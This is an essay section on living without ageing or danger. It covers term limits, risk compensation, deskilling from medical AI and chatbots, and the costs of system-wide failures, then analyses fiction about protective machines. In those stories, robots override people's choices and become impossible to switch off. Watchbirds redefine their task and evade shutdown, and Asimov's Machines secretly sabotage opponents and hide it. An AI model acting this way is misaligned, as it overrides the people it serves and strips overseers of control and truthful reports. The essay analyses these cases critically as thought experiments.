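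*Forever Leaders* suggests term limits as a substitute for mortality, but adds that a single safeguard would be too fragile. Where governments obey them, term limits replace leaders sooner than death does. The Belfer Center's *Term Limits at Home and Abroad* notes that US Supreme Court judges serve for life. If the nine judges never retired and each had a 0.07 per cent annual risk of death, a seat would become vacant about once every 159 years, compared with once every two years under staggered 18-year terms.

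However, nearly one in four presidents who faced a term limit tried to get round it, according to a 2020 analysis cited in the encyclopedia article *Term limit*. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) describes several methods, including delaying elections and choosing a loyal successor. China amended its constitution in 2018 so that Xi Jinping could remain president. Public opposition can help stop such attempts, and Noyes and Reece (2024) report that African citizens overwhelmingly oppose them.

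Rulers who didn't age would have more time to try to abolish term limits. If a president had a 10 per cent chance of doing so each decade, he would have a 96 per cent chance of succeeding within 300 years. In a country with independent courts and fair elections, term limits could probably replace death as a way of removing leaders, but they are much less likely to remove a dictator who controls the courts and elections.

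The risk of longer-lived dictators doesn't justify withholding treatment from everyone. *Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators* compares this to refusing to cure a fatal disease that everyone has, to make sure a dictator dies of it. Relying on ageing to remove a dictator from a country of 50 million people would mean letting it kill nearly all of them, and another dictator might take his place. A commenter on *Against immortality?* expects research to lengthen life by about a year at a time, which would give countries time to adjust their institutions.

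### How long people want to live

Surveys suggest that most Americans want to live longer than they can expect to, but not centuries longer. In September 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 8,750 American adults, "If you had a choice, until what age would you want to live?"

| Desired age | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| 80 or younger | 25% |
| 81–90 | 29% |
| 91–100 | 27% |
| 101–120 | 6% |
| 121 or older | 5% |
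| No answer | 8% |

The median answer was 90, the same as in a survey Pew Research Center (2013) published twelve years earlier. That survey also asked about medical treatments that would slow ageing and let people live to 120. Fifty-six per cent said they wouldn't want such a treatment (BenefitsPRO, 2013), although 68 per cent thought other people might have it (Nature World News, 2013).

The 2025 question didn't say how healthy people would be. Someone who pictures a 120-year-old in a nursing home may choose 90, and might answer differently if offered the body of a 30-year-old. People may also change their minds as they approach the age they chose. (Some may want a limit because they think mortality gives life its value, which is a separate philosophical question.)

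The size of the population would also depend on how many people refused treatment. If 56 per cent of Swedes refused and the rest stopped ageing at 60, Sweden would have about 9 per cent fewer people in 2105 than in 2005, according to a straight-line estimate based on Gavrilov and Gavrilova's projections.

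## How protected people change their behaviour and lose skills

People may behave differently once a system protects them, but most estimates of the lives such a system could save are based on how people behave now. A driver with better brakes can drive faster, and a doctor whose computer points out tumours can look less carefully herself. Changes like these could undo part of the protection while the system works, or make things much worse when it stops working.

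### Taking more risks because it feels safe

*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because one feels better protected. It happens only when a person notices the protection, feels safer because of it and has something to gain from being less careful, such as arriving earlier. A steel beam hidden inside a car door probably doesn't change how people drive, because they don't notice it.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous. In the 1960s the American government began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, stronger windscreens and other safety features in new cars (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman and Strong describe how his research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate and found no benefit. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile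 Safety*, concluded that the rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. By his account, fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and others outside them did.

These findings depend on the estimate of what would have happened without the rules. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) pointed out that Peltzman worked from trends in published death figures. Other researchers got different answers. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated the same basic model with richer data and found little or no compensation. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some compensation but thought the engineering gains far outweighed it. According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006),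 most tests had found some compensation but had used aggregate data. Such data can't show whether the drivers who gained the protection were the ones who became careless.

Suppose a seat belt cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 25 per cent, and belted drivers crash 10 per cent more often. Driver deaths are then

0.75 × 1.10 = 0.825

of their old level, so the belt still prevents 17.5 per cent of them. Pedestrians get nothing from the belt, and 10 per cent more of them die. To cancel the whole benefit to themselves, drivers would have to crash a third more often. Better protection is harder to cancel. If a device prevented 90 per cent of deaths in crashes, drivers would have to crash ten times as often to end up where they started.

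Some people might take enough extra risk to cancel out a safety improvement. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* concludes that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. But ordinary drivers have much less reason to trade safety for speed than racing drivers, who earn their living by doing so.

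Experiments with anti-lock brakes avoid the problem of national totals. These brakes stop the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes an experiment in Munich in which researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. They wanted to test *risk homeostasis theory*, the idea that people adjust their behaviour until the danger returns to a level they accept. They collected accident records from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour in 1985 and 1986. People usually cite the experiment as showing that the taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents overall. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions.

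Random assignment makes this better evidence than Peltzman's, because careless drivers couldn't choose the safer cars. But it doesn't show that drivers always cancel out a safety gain by driving less carefully. For example, a car that stops sharply is easier to hit from behind, so the number of accidents can stay high even if nobody drives differently.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people do drive differently. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* reports that airport taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely than those without. They didn't go faster, though traffic may have been too dense to let them. In the United States, NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, gave drivers instrumented cars for two months, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without, and found no significant difference in how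 they drove. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?* describes a Dutch experiment in which people who never normally wore seat belts drove faster, followed more closely and braked later when they wore them at the experimenter's request. The article argues that risk compensation is real but doesn't cancel the benefit of protection. American football players, for example, tackle harder in padding but still get hurt far less than they would without it.

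Risk compensation probably offsets part of most safety gains, and the amount depends on how people can change their behaviour in response. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't drive less carefully, but people outside the taxi can take more risks around it.

### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models a pedestrian crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield and both lose badly if neither does. In the model, pedestrians yield to human drivers, who may be drunk or looking at a phone. They walk out in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars will monitor the road, follow the law and stop. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* also reports both results.

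In this model, pedestrians trade the safety gain for convenience when crossing the road, which delays car passengers. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball imagines Manhattan and central San Francisco gridlocked by 2050. He also thinks city centres could become much more pleasant to walk in. But slow journeys might put people off driverless cars, and then fewer streets would get the safety benefit. A city could speed up traffic again with fences and jaywalking fines, but these would restrict pedestrians.

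The prediction holds only if pedestrians know which cars are driverless. While human drivers share the road, someone who can't tell which cars are which has reason to wait, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*. The model also assumes the car can always stop in time. At 50 kilometres an hour, even a car with no reaction time needs about 14 metres to stop, so it will hit a pedestrian who trusts it to stop and steps out 10 metres ahead.

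Suppose a pedestrian has 40 years left to live and would save ten seconds by crossing the road now. Forty years is about 126 million times as long as ten seconds, so if she cares only about time, she should cross only when her chance of being killed is below 1 in 126 million. People clearly don't calculate like this, because they already run across roads in front of human drivers.

### Why a longer life might make people more careful

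If they did calculate like this, the end of ageing would make them extremely cautious. An activity with a 1 in 100,000 chance of death costs someone with 40 years left

40 years / 100,000 ≈ 3.5 hours

of expected life. For someone with an average of 1,400 years left, the same activity costs about 5 days.

Machines could also make the activity safer. The table is based on the assumptions that they remove 90 per cent of the danger and that, where medicine has treated ageing, fewer accidents and less violence raise the average remaining life to 3,600 years.

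| Situation | Chance of death | Average years left | Expected life lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 in 100,000 | 40 | 3.5 hours |
| 90% prevention, ageing unchanged | 1 in 1,000,000 | 40 | 21 minutes |
| No prevention, ageing treated | 1 in 100,000 | 1,400 | 5 days |
| 90% prevention, ageing treated | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,600 | 32 hours |

Protection gives people reason to take more risks if they still age, and fewer if they don't. When climbing is ten times safer than today, a day of it shortens an ageing person's expected life by a tenth as much as it does now, so they have reason to climb more. For someone who doesn't age, the expected loss is nine times today's despite the lower risk of death, because they have so many more years to lose.

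Regular habits matter more than single outings. Someone with 40 years left who takes a 1 in 100,000 risk of death every week, perhaps by riding a motorcycle, loses about 5 months of expected life. For someone who doesn't age, the same habit raises the annual risk of death from 0.0007 to 0.00122, which cuts the average remaining life from 1,400 years to about 820.

Present behaviour suggests that people wouldn't live by this arithmetic. A man of 20 has several times as many years to lose as a man of 75, yet young men are the ones notorious for dangerous driving. This comparison isn't decisive, because age changes much else besides the number of years left. People also care less about distant years. At Bostrom's discount rate of 3 per cent, having 1,400 years left instead of 40 would less than double the expected loss from the single outing. Someone who wants to live to 90, as the typical American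 in Pew's survey did, might not count the later centuries as a loss at all.

Caution would probably still rise in a world without ageing, but by much less than the factor of 35 between 40 years and 1,400. Hall and Jones's argument that people spend more on extra years as they get richer applies to caution as well as to medicine. People who had seen friends live for 300 years might also be more shocked by an early death than we could calculate. Even a modest rise in caution could make it hard to recruit firefighters and others who must go towards danger when machines can't.

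### Losing skills that machines have taken over

*Deskilling* is the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work that kept people in practice. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained how this happens in automated plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits.

Engineers automate whatever they can and leave human operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators who rarely control the plant by hand lose their fine sense of timing. They could once move the process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but now they repeatedly overshoot and correct. Their skill has therefore declined by the time they have to take over, which requires more skill than usual because something has gone wrong and the plant is behaving oddly.

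Watching an automated machine doesn't keep an operator ready to take over. Even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. If a factory asks operators to write down the readings, they can copy the numbers without taking them in. When an emergency comes, they need time to find out what state the plant is in. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

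Bainbridge also noted that the people supervising automated plants in the early 1980s had mostly learnt their trade on manual ones, and that their successors would not have that experience. The first generation of supervisors may therefore cope well with breakdowns and make the arrangement look safer than it is. Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on human training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

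She drew on some experiments but mainly argued from how skills and attention work. The best-known measurements for protective AI systems come from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 patients to 22.4 per cent of 648 (the plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage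 points). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

The fall is surprisingly large and fast for such experienced people, and there are several other possible explanations. The study did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period. The later patients were a little younger, which lowers detection, and included more men, which raises it. The researchers adjusted for both, and the fall remained. But Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people off their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The new patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

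Detection with the software in the later period was 25.3 per cent, lower than detection without it in the earlier period. That could be chance, but one would also expect it if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study had no figures for how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the number of advanced adenomas per patient didn't fall, and that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

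A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This is quicker to record than adenoma detection, but the two measures are not directly comparable.

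| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After they stopped using the software, six of the Norwegian doctors did worse than at the start, five did better and two were about the same. Neither the experienced nor the inexperienced group had changed significantly after adjusting for differences between patients. The trial is limited, though, because three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and trainees may improve over two years whatever software they use. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill.

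Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the software has gone. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused when working alone, which sounds more like a change of habit than a loss of knowledge. The distinction would matter a great deal in a breakdown, because doctors who have merely stopped concentrating can start again within days, but successors who have never learnt to find an adenoma unaided can't.

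Direct evidence of deskilling in medicine is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found only one study that measured it directly in clinicians, the Polish one. Some evidence points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own. Software can be a good way to teach beginners what an adenoma looks like.

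Experiments outside medicine are cleaner but much shorter. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people a chatbot while they worked through fraction problems, then took it away without warning. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people in the final analysis, the chatbot group solved 71 per cent of the last three problems and the others solved 77 per cent. (An earlier version found a bigger gap, 57 against 74 per cent, but its rules for excluding people had probably left more weak mathematicians in the chatbot group.)

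The chatbot group probably did worse because they had missed the practice that the others got from the earlier problems. Ten minutes with a chatbot is too short a time for an adult to forget fractions. Consistent with this explanation, people who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 65 per cent on the test, while those who asked for hints scored 76 per cent, about the same as people with no chatbot. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which reports a logic-puzzle experiment, likewise links later performance more closely to how much people kept reasoning for themselves than to how often they asked for help.

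Designers can therefore reduce deskilling where the machine works alongside a person. They can make it wait until the user has tried the task, or have it give a hint before the answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that giving people feedback on their own thinking led them to hand less of the work to a chatbot. None of these methods helps when the machine works alone, as a driverless taxi does, because the passenger takes no part in the driving.

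### Forgetting what the protection is for

A society can also prevent a danger so well that people lose interest in it, and their inattention can weaken the protection.

Vaccination is the usual example. While measles is common, parents see children seriously ill with it and want the vaccine. Once nearly everyone has had the vaccine, they hardly ever see the disease, but they still hear about side effects, both real and imagined. The risk to one unvaccinated child really is small by then, because the other children block the infection. If enough parents reason this way, it returns. One person with measles would infect about 15 others in a population with no immunity, so to stop it spreading, the immune share of the population must exceed

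1 − 1/15 ≈ 93 per cent

A fall in vaccination coverage from 95 to 90 per cent can be enough to let outbreaks grow. In Britain in the 1970s, a scare that the whooping cough vaccine caused brain damage cut vaccination from roughly four children in five to roughly one in three, and large epidemics followed. Parents then went back to vaccinating. The scare started the decline, but forgetting the disease contributed, because parents who had recently seen it would have been less swayed. Such a decline isn't inevitable, since in most rich countries the great majority of parents still vaccinate against diseases they have never seen.

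People move closer to the danger when flood defences are built. Suppose a river floods a plain with 100 houses every ten years, an average of 10 flooded houses a year. The town builds a wall that only a once-in-200-years flood can overtop. If nobody else moved in, the average would fall to half a house a year. But the land now looks safe, so builders put up more houses. With 1,000 houses the average is 5 a year, still half of what it was. With more than 2,000 it is higher than before the wall. Long before the town reaches that size, it has replaced frequent small floods that everyone knew how to handle with a rare one that hits every house at once and that almost nobody living there has experienced.

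The flood wall also has to be maintained. After fifty years without a flood, spending on repairs looks wasteful, and the engineer who asks for it can point only to floods that didn't happen. Bainbridge observes that operators similarly stop watching automatic controls that have worked well for a long time. An alarm can warn them of a fault, but someone still has to notice if the alarm breaks. Staging artificial failures to keep operators alert may make them stop trusting the machine, so drills that everyone knows are drills seem better.

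AI protection could be easier to neglect than vaccines or flood walls. Parents take their children to be vaccinated, and people can see a flood wall. But people who grew up with software that quietly prevented poisonings, fires and assaults might not know which dangers it was handling, or that some of them existed.

### When the whole system fails at once

Suppose accidents, violence and sudden illness would kill 100,000 people a year in a country of 50 million with no protective system. A system prevents 90 per cent of these deaths while it works, so 10,000 people a year still die. After decades, it fails everywhere on the same day. By then, people have forgotten how to drive, doctors can't diagnose without software, and towns have built houses on flood plains. During the failure, people die at *k* times the rate they would if the country had never had the system, where *k* is greater than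 1 because people have lost skills and taken on more risk.

If the system is down for a fraction *f* of the time, the average death rate, relative to having no system, is

(1 − *f*) × 0.1 + *f* × *k*

The system saves lives overall as long as this is below 1, which means

*f* < 0.9 / (*k* − 0.1)

| Death rate during a failure, compared with never having had the system | Longest downtime at which it still saves lives |
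|---|---|
| 2 times | 47% of the time, or 173 days a year |
| 10 times | 9% of the time, or 33 days a year |
| 100 times | 0.9% of the time, or about 3 days a year |

Even a severe failure can fall within these limits. If a system fails for one month every ten years, and deaths during that month run at ten times the unprotected rate, about 83,000 people die that month. It would probably be remembered as the worst disaster in the country's history. But over the ten years about 182,000 people die in total, compared with a million without the system. Judged by deaths alone, abandoning the system after such a month would be a serious mistake.

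The answer changes if a failure does lasting damage. If deaths rose to 100 times the unprotected rate, a year-long failure would kill 10 million people, a fifth of the population. The system saves 90,000 lives a year, so it would take about 111 years to save that many. The survivors might also be unable to restore farms, hospitals and power, and then deaths would stay high long after the software was working again. If a failure could kill everyone, no number of good years would make up for the loss of all later generations, assuming those generations count.

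A failure also does more harm if it happens everywhere at once. If each town lost its system for three or four days a year, at different times, neighbouring towns could send doctors and drivers, and *k* might stay close to 1. If every town instead lost its system for the same full year once a century, the total downtime would be about the same, but no town would have anyone to send. Running several independently designed systems might not reduce the total downtime, but it would keep most failures local, and these smaller failures would give people some practice.

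For the same reason, a better system can cost more lives. Compare two systems that are each down 1 per cent of the time. One prevents 90 per cent of deaths, and people who still see some danger keep enough skill to hold *k* at 5. The average death rate is then about 15 per cent of the unprotected rate. The other prevents 99 per cent, people lose nearly all their skill, and *k* rises to 20. Its average is about 21 per cent. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how fast *k* would really grow, but engineers who tested the two systems only while they were running would choose the wrong one. (A high *k* would also make it dangerous to switch a system off deliberately.)

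Practice could lower *k*, but it would take up people's time. Suppose 30 million adults each spent one day a year learning to cope without the system, and this cut *k* from 10 to 5. If the system were down 1 per cent of the time, the training would save an average of 5,000 lives a year and take 6,000 days, or about 16 years of people's time, for each life saved. That looks worthwhile if each person saved has 40 years left. If the system were down only 0.1 per cent of the time, each life saved would take 164 years of training, and most people would reasonably skip it. A very reliable system would therefore probably need a paid reserve of drivers, nurses and engineers who practised often, and a government willing to keep paying them through decades when they were not needed.

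## Fictional worlds of complete protection

No real society is free of accidents and violence, but novelists have imagined several that are, and their stories can serve as thought experiments. In *Betryzacja i etykosfera*, a study of two novels by Stanisław Lem, Kobiela (2022) divides such an experiment into a base (the assumptions about an invention) and a result (the society that the writer derives from them). The result is informative about the invention only if it follows from the base. A writer can also make the society miserable by adding other causes of misery, and readers may not notice if the scenes are vivid enough.

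### Robots that guard people from harm

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", Underhill sells clumsy household robots in a small town until a far better kind, the humanoids, arrives. The humanoids follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and one great brain on a distant planet controls them all. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after one of his earlier discoveries led to a war that destroyed his world, and he designed them so that nobody could misuse them.

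The humanoids take over without a fight. In the version printed in Astounding Science Fiction (1947), one of them asks Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for its services and tells him he has no real choice. One of his salesmen quits because he has a humanoid and no longer needs to work. The bank, impressed by the newcomers' large deposit, stops lending to Underhill. When he drives through a stop light, a humanoid explains that driving is too dangerous for humans and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

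Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* notes that the humanoids also forbid Underhill's wife to cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces, or to read novels, because novels are about unhappy people in danger. The humanoids operate on the brains of people who find life under these rules unbearable. Sledge tries to destroy the central brain, fails, and comes back from surgery happy. The humanoids blame his opposition on a brain tumour, according to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*. Underhill goes home and sits with folded hands, because there is nothing left for him to do.

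The prohibitions follow from the directive if "harm" includes every risk, however small, and if guarding people always comes before obeying them. Suppose that cooking a meal carries a 1 in 100 million chance of death. That shortens the expected life of someone with 40 years left by about 13 seconds, which most people who like cooking would accept. But the directive makes no exception for risks people take to do something they enjoy. The humanoids also treat unhappiness as a harm, but surgery removes it more reliably than letting people cook again would.

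Humanoid rule is permanent for other reasons. A single brain controls all the humanoids, Sledge chose to put it beyond human control, and the humanoids can defeat anyone who attacks them. If the same robots had an off switch, annoyed customers would return them.

### Machines that stop murderers

In Robert Sheckley's 1953 story *Watchbird*, flying machines have the narrower task of stopping murder. They detect the brain waves and gland secretions of someone about to kill and knock him down with an electric shock. Some killers don't produce these signs, so this method alone would stop only an estimated 70 per cent of murders. The manufacturers therefore add circuits that let the watchbirds learn new signs and share them with one another. The engineers define murder as violence by which one living organism injures another or stops it from functioning.

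Violent crime falls by half, and then by half again. After that the watchbirds begin to stop other people as well.

| Person stopped | Why the watchbirds intervene |
|---|---|
| Robber about to shoot a grocer | He shows the usual bodily signs |
| Hired killer who feels nothing | The watchbirds have learnt other signs |
| Slaughterhouse worker | A cow is a living organism |
| Executioner | The definition makes no exception for the law |
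| Surgeon | Cutting a patient is violence |
| Engineer switching off a watchbird | The watchbirds now count themselves as living |
| Driver switching off a car | A car runs, as a watchbird does |
| Farmer ploughing | The Earth now counts as living too |

The original definition covers the slaughterhouse worker, the executioner and the surgeon because the engineers wrote "living organism" when they meant human victims, and forgot about lawful killing and helpful injuries. The later cases also assume that the watchbirds can change what "living" means without anyone checking. The watchbirds have no central control, so engineers can switch them off only one at a time, when they come in for weekly repairs. After the first few are switched off, the rest stay away.

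The cleverest step in the story concerns counting. As the definition of murder widens, the watchbirds record more murders, conclude that stunning people has failed, and start to kill. Meanwhile the number of real homicides rises above its old level, because the watchbirds are busy guarding cars and spiders. Any system that judges its success by a count it can redefine could make the same mistake. A short trial wouldn't have revealed the problem, since the reports from the first week were excellent. (Real institutions can also enlarge their own tasks, though for different reasons.)

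Gelsen, one of the manufacturers, argues that nobody could correct the definition without knowing exactly what murder is, and that people who knew this wouldn't need watchbirds. The second claim is wrong, because many murderers know what murder is. He has better reason to worry about the remedy. The government orders a faster machine, the Hawk, to hunt the watchbirds, and the engineers leave out any restricting circuits to save time. In the last scene, a Hawk discovers that there are other living things to kill.

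### Machines that manage the economy in secret

The watchbirds stop the harvest and cause a famine, which they ignore because their task covers only acts, not omissions. Isaac Asimov's robots have a broader duty. His First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The inaction clause would keep a machine from overlooking a famine, but it would also give the machine a reason to take charge of nearly everything.

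In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", set in 2052, four Machines manage the economies of the world's four regions. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, notices small errors in their work, which have hurt people connected with the Society for Humanity, an anti-Machine movement. He suspects that the Society's members are disobeying instructions in order to make the Machines look bad, and he wants to suppress the movement.

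The robot expert Susan Calvin tells Byerley that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity. Because they believe that humanity needs them, they remove their opponents from positions of influence, and they hide this to avoid upsetting anyone. Byerley is horrified that people have lost control of their future. Calvin replies that people never had control, because economic and natural forces always decided their future.

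Changing the law to protect "humanity" instead of "a human being" lets a machine ruin one man's career for everyone else's benefit, which a law protecting each person would forbid. It also gives a machine that thinks itself indispensable a reason to protect itself, even if it has no wish for power. These consequences follow from the law, but Asimov also assumes that the Machines are right about what is good for people. Byerley couldn't tell if they were mistaken, because they would hide their actions just as carefully.

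According to Troynovant, Asimov saw the fear of robots as ignorance and superstition, backed by the self-interest of the rich and powerful. Williamson feared robots that were too eager to help. In both stories, though, people lose control to well-meaning machines.

### A procedure that removes aggression

Lem thought about such inventions for decades. During the German occupation of Lwów he had to hide because of his Jewish origins. Kobiela quotes the critic Jerzy Jarzębski's view that the horror of the war drove Lem to keep imagining a happy and safe society, which Lem considered a duty of scholars and philosophers. But Lem tended to conclude that the disadvantages of his inventions outweighed their benefits.

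In *Return from the Stars*, the astronaut Hal Bregg comes home from a voyage that lasted ten years for him and 127 years on Earth. Everyone now undergoes *betrization*, a compulsory enzyme treatment that acts on the developing forebrain early in life. It reduces aggressive drives by 80 to 88 per cent and stops people from associating aggression with pleasant feelings. It also reduces their willingness to risk their own lives by an average of 87 per cent. Only 18 per cent of treated people can act out a murder on a dummy, and only if they are completely certain it is a dummy.

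Like the philosophers' "God Machine", betrization prevents violence by removing the motive. In Lem's novel, a treated person doesn't kill because the idea couldn't occur to him. Kobiela takes this to mean he can picture a murder but feels no urge to commit one. If he couldn't picture one, the treatment would have damaged his intelligence, but Lem's premise is that it doesn't affect intelligence or personality.

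War and violence have disappeared, but Bregg finds the new society shallow, with little curiosity, deep feeling or serious culture. Jarzębski (1977) points out in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary* that its people have given up space travel without any sense of loss. Bregg thinks that removing a person's capacity to kill is a kind of mutilation, although he eventually accepts the society.

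The treatment would greatly reduce violence, though perhaps not as completely as the novel suggests. If homicides fell in proportion to aggressive drives, the world's 400,000 a year would drop to between 48,000 and 80,000. Homicide would end only if killing required a stronger drive than any treated person had left.

The dull culture in Lem's novel is harder to explain. Kobiela's main objection is that Lem assumes aggression and risk-taking go together. Most of the benefits come from removing aggression, while most of the costs, such as the flat emotional life and the end of dangerous exploration, seem to come from removing the willingness to take risks. A more precise treatment might remove only aggression, so a peaceful society could still have explorers. Kobiela suspects this version didn't interest Lem because his real subject was safety.

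People also learnt to control gravity while Bregg was away. This may have changed their culture, which makes it harder to tell what betrization caused. Bregg is a poor judge of a cautious society, because he once chose to spend ten years on a dangerous voyage. Jarzębski remarks that Lem leads readers to share the astronauts' disgust.

Kobiela thinks the arguments for and against betrization are roughly balanced when considered apart from the novel. He cites a chapter by Peter Swirski, who calls it the worst solution "except for all others" in the title. Even the smaller fall in homicides would save 320,000 people a year, not counting people who would have died in wars. Lem makes the loss of culture easier to notice than the lives saved, because Bregg experiences the loss and complains about it, while nothing happens to the people who would otherwise have died.

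### An environment that blocks violence

In *Observation on the Spot*, Lem puts the protection in the surroundings rather than in the brain. The traveller Ijon Tichy visits a planet of intelligent birds, where the state of Luzania has filled its environment with *bystry*, microscopic devices that together form an "ethicsphere". Its designers want to make crime as physically impossible as walking through a wall.

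The director of the institute responsible for the system demonstrates it by asking Tichy to slap him. As Tichy swings, his jacket sleeve goes as stiff as a metal pipe, and it softens only when he gives up the idea. He takes off his jacket, and then his shirt, which has started to react too. When he tries again, the floor turns slippery and he falls. The director explains that the intention to attack releases adrenaline into the blood, tenses the muscles and changes the electric charge of the skin. The bystry detect these signs in the attacker and fear in the victim. They also cushion collisions, break down poisons and prevent disease, and might make a kind of immortality possible.

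Many Luzanians try to escape this protection by travelling to Kurdlandia, a hostile neighbouring country that has no bystry. Some of them kidnap Tichy and try to kill him, which they can attempt because a visitor from another planet is new to the system.

Kobiela collects several objections to the ethicsphere. Lem said that Luzanians obey an outside compulsion instead of a morality they have made their own. In the novel, a computer that simulates the philosopher Bertrand Russell compares the system to a vast number of invisible straitjackets. Łukasz Kucharczyk, a literary scholar, considers the ethicsphere even more morally doubtful than betrization because people still want to hit someone but never can, which he thinks is especially frustrating.

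Kobiela rejects the comparison with prison, arguing that a prisoner loses his freedom while a Luzanian loses only the ability to succeed in harmful acts. Another speaker in the novel asks whether it isn't better when nobody can make a lampshade out of anybody else. This alludes to the Nazi camps, so Lem can hardly have meant it only as a joke. The speaker adds that people who are unhappy unless others suffer can stay unhappy. Lem never gave a final verdict, and doubted that anyone could say in the abstract whether such protection was worth having.

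The ethicsphere also has the practical advantage that most of its mistakes do little harm. If a sleeve wrongly stiffened for five seconds every day, its wearer would lose about 30 minutes a year. That is a nuisance, but far better than a false alarm that brings armed police. Luzania could therefore tolerate many more false alarms than a society that relies on arrests.

Some mistakes would still be fatal. A woman who snatches a child out of the path of a cart is tense and full of adrenaline, and the child is afraid of her, so the bystry could register the rescue as an assault. If her sleeves then stiffened for five seconds, the child would die. Lem expected better versions of the lie detector to distinguish assault from play, sport and sex, so people might still be able to box. The bystry might also detect very little in a calm murderer like Sheckley's hired killer, who felt nothing as he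 took aim. Lem doesn't show that machines could solve either problem.

Some Luzanians would plausibly travel abroad to experience danger, since real tourists already pay for it. Widespread misery is less certain, and Kobiela points out that Luzania's unusual political system makes it hard to blame such misery on the bystry alone. Being able to leave also makes Luzania slightly better than the world of the humanoids, where people have nowhere to go.

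Kobiela's most useful conclusion is that both of Lem's inventions provide safety, not morality. Betrization removes an instinct without improving anyone's character, and the bystry respond to bodies without understanding people's reasons. He suggests "securitosphere" as a more accurate name than "ethicsphere". Criticizing such inventions for not making people virtuous is then a bit like criticizing a seat belt for not teaching good driving. He thinks people should judge them mainly by whether they work and do more good than harm. This answers Lem's complaint about outside compulsion fairly well, but not Kucharczyk's, because frustration is also a harm and a fair calculation would have to include it.

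### Two later novels

In Project Itoh's novel *Harmony* (2008), devices inside adults' bodies monitor their health, and a society that regards every citizen as a precious resource presses them to live well and be kind. Some young people respond by trying to kill themselves. In the end, a program removes human self-awareness, and people live together in perfect agreement. This outcome makes sense if the only aim is a healthy and orderly population, but not if health matters because people can enjoy it.

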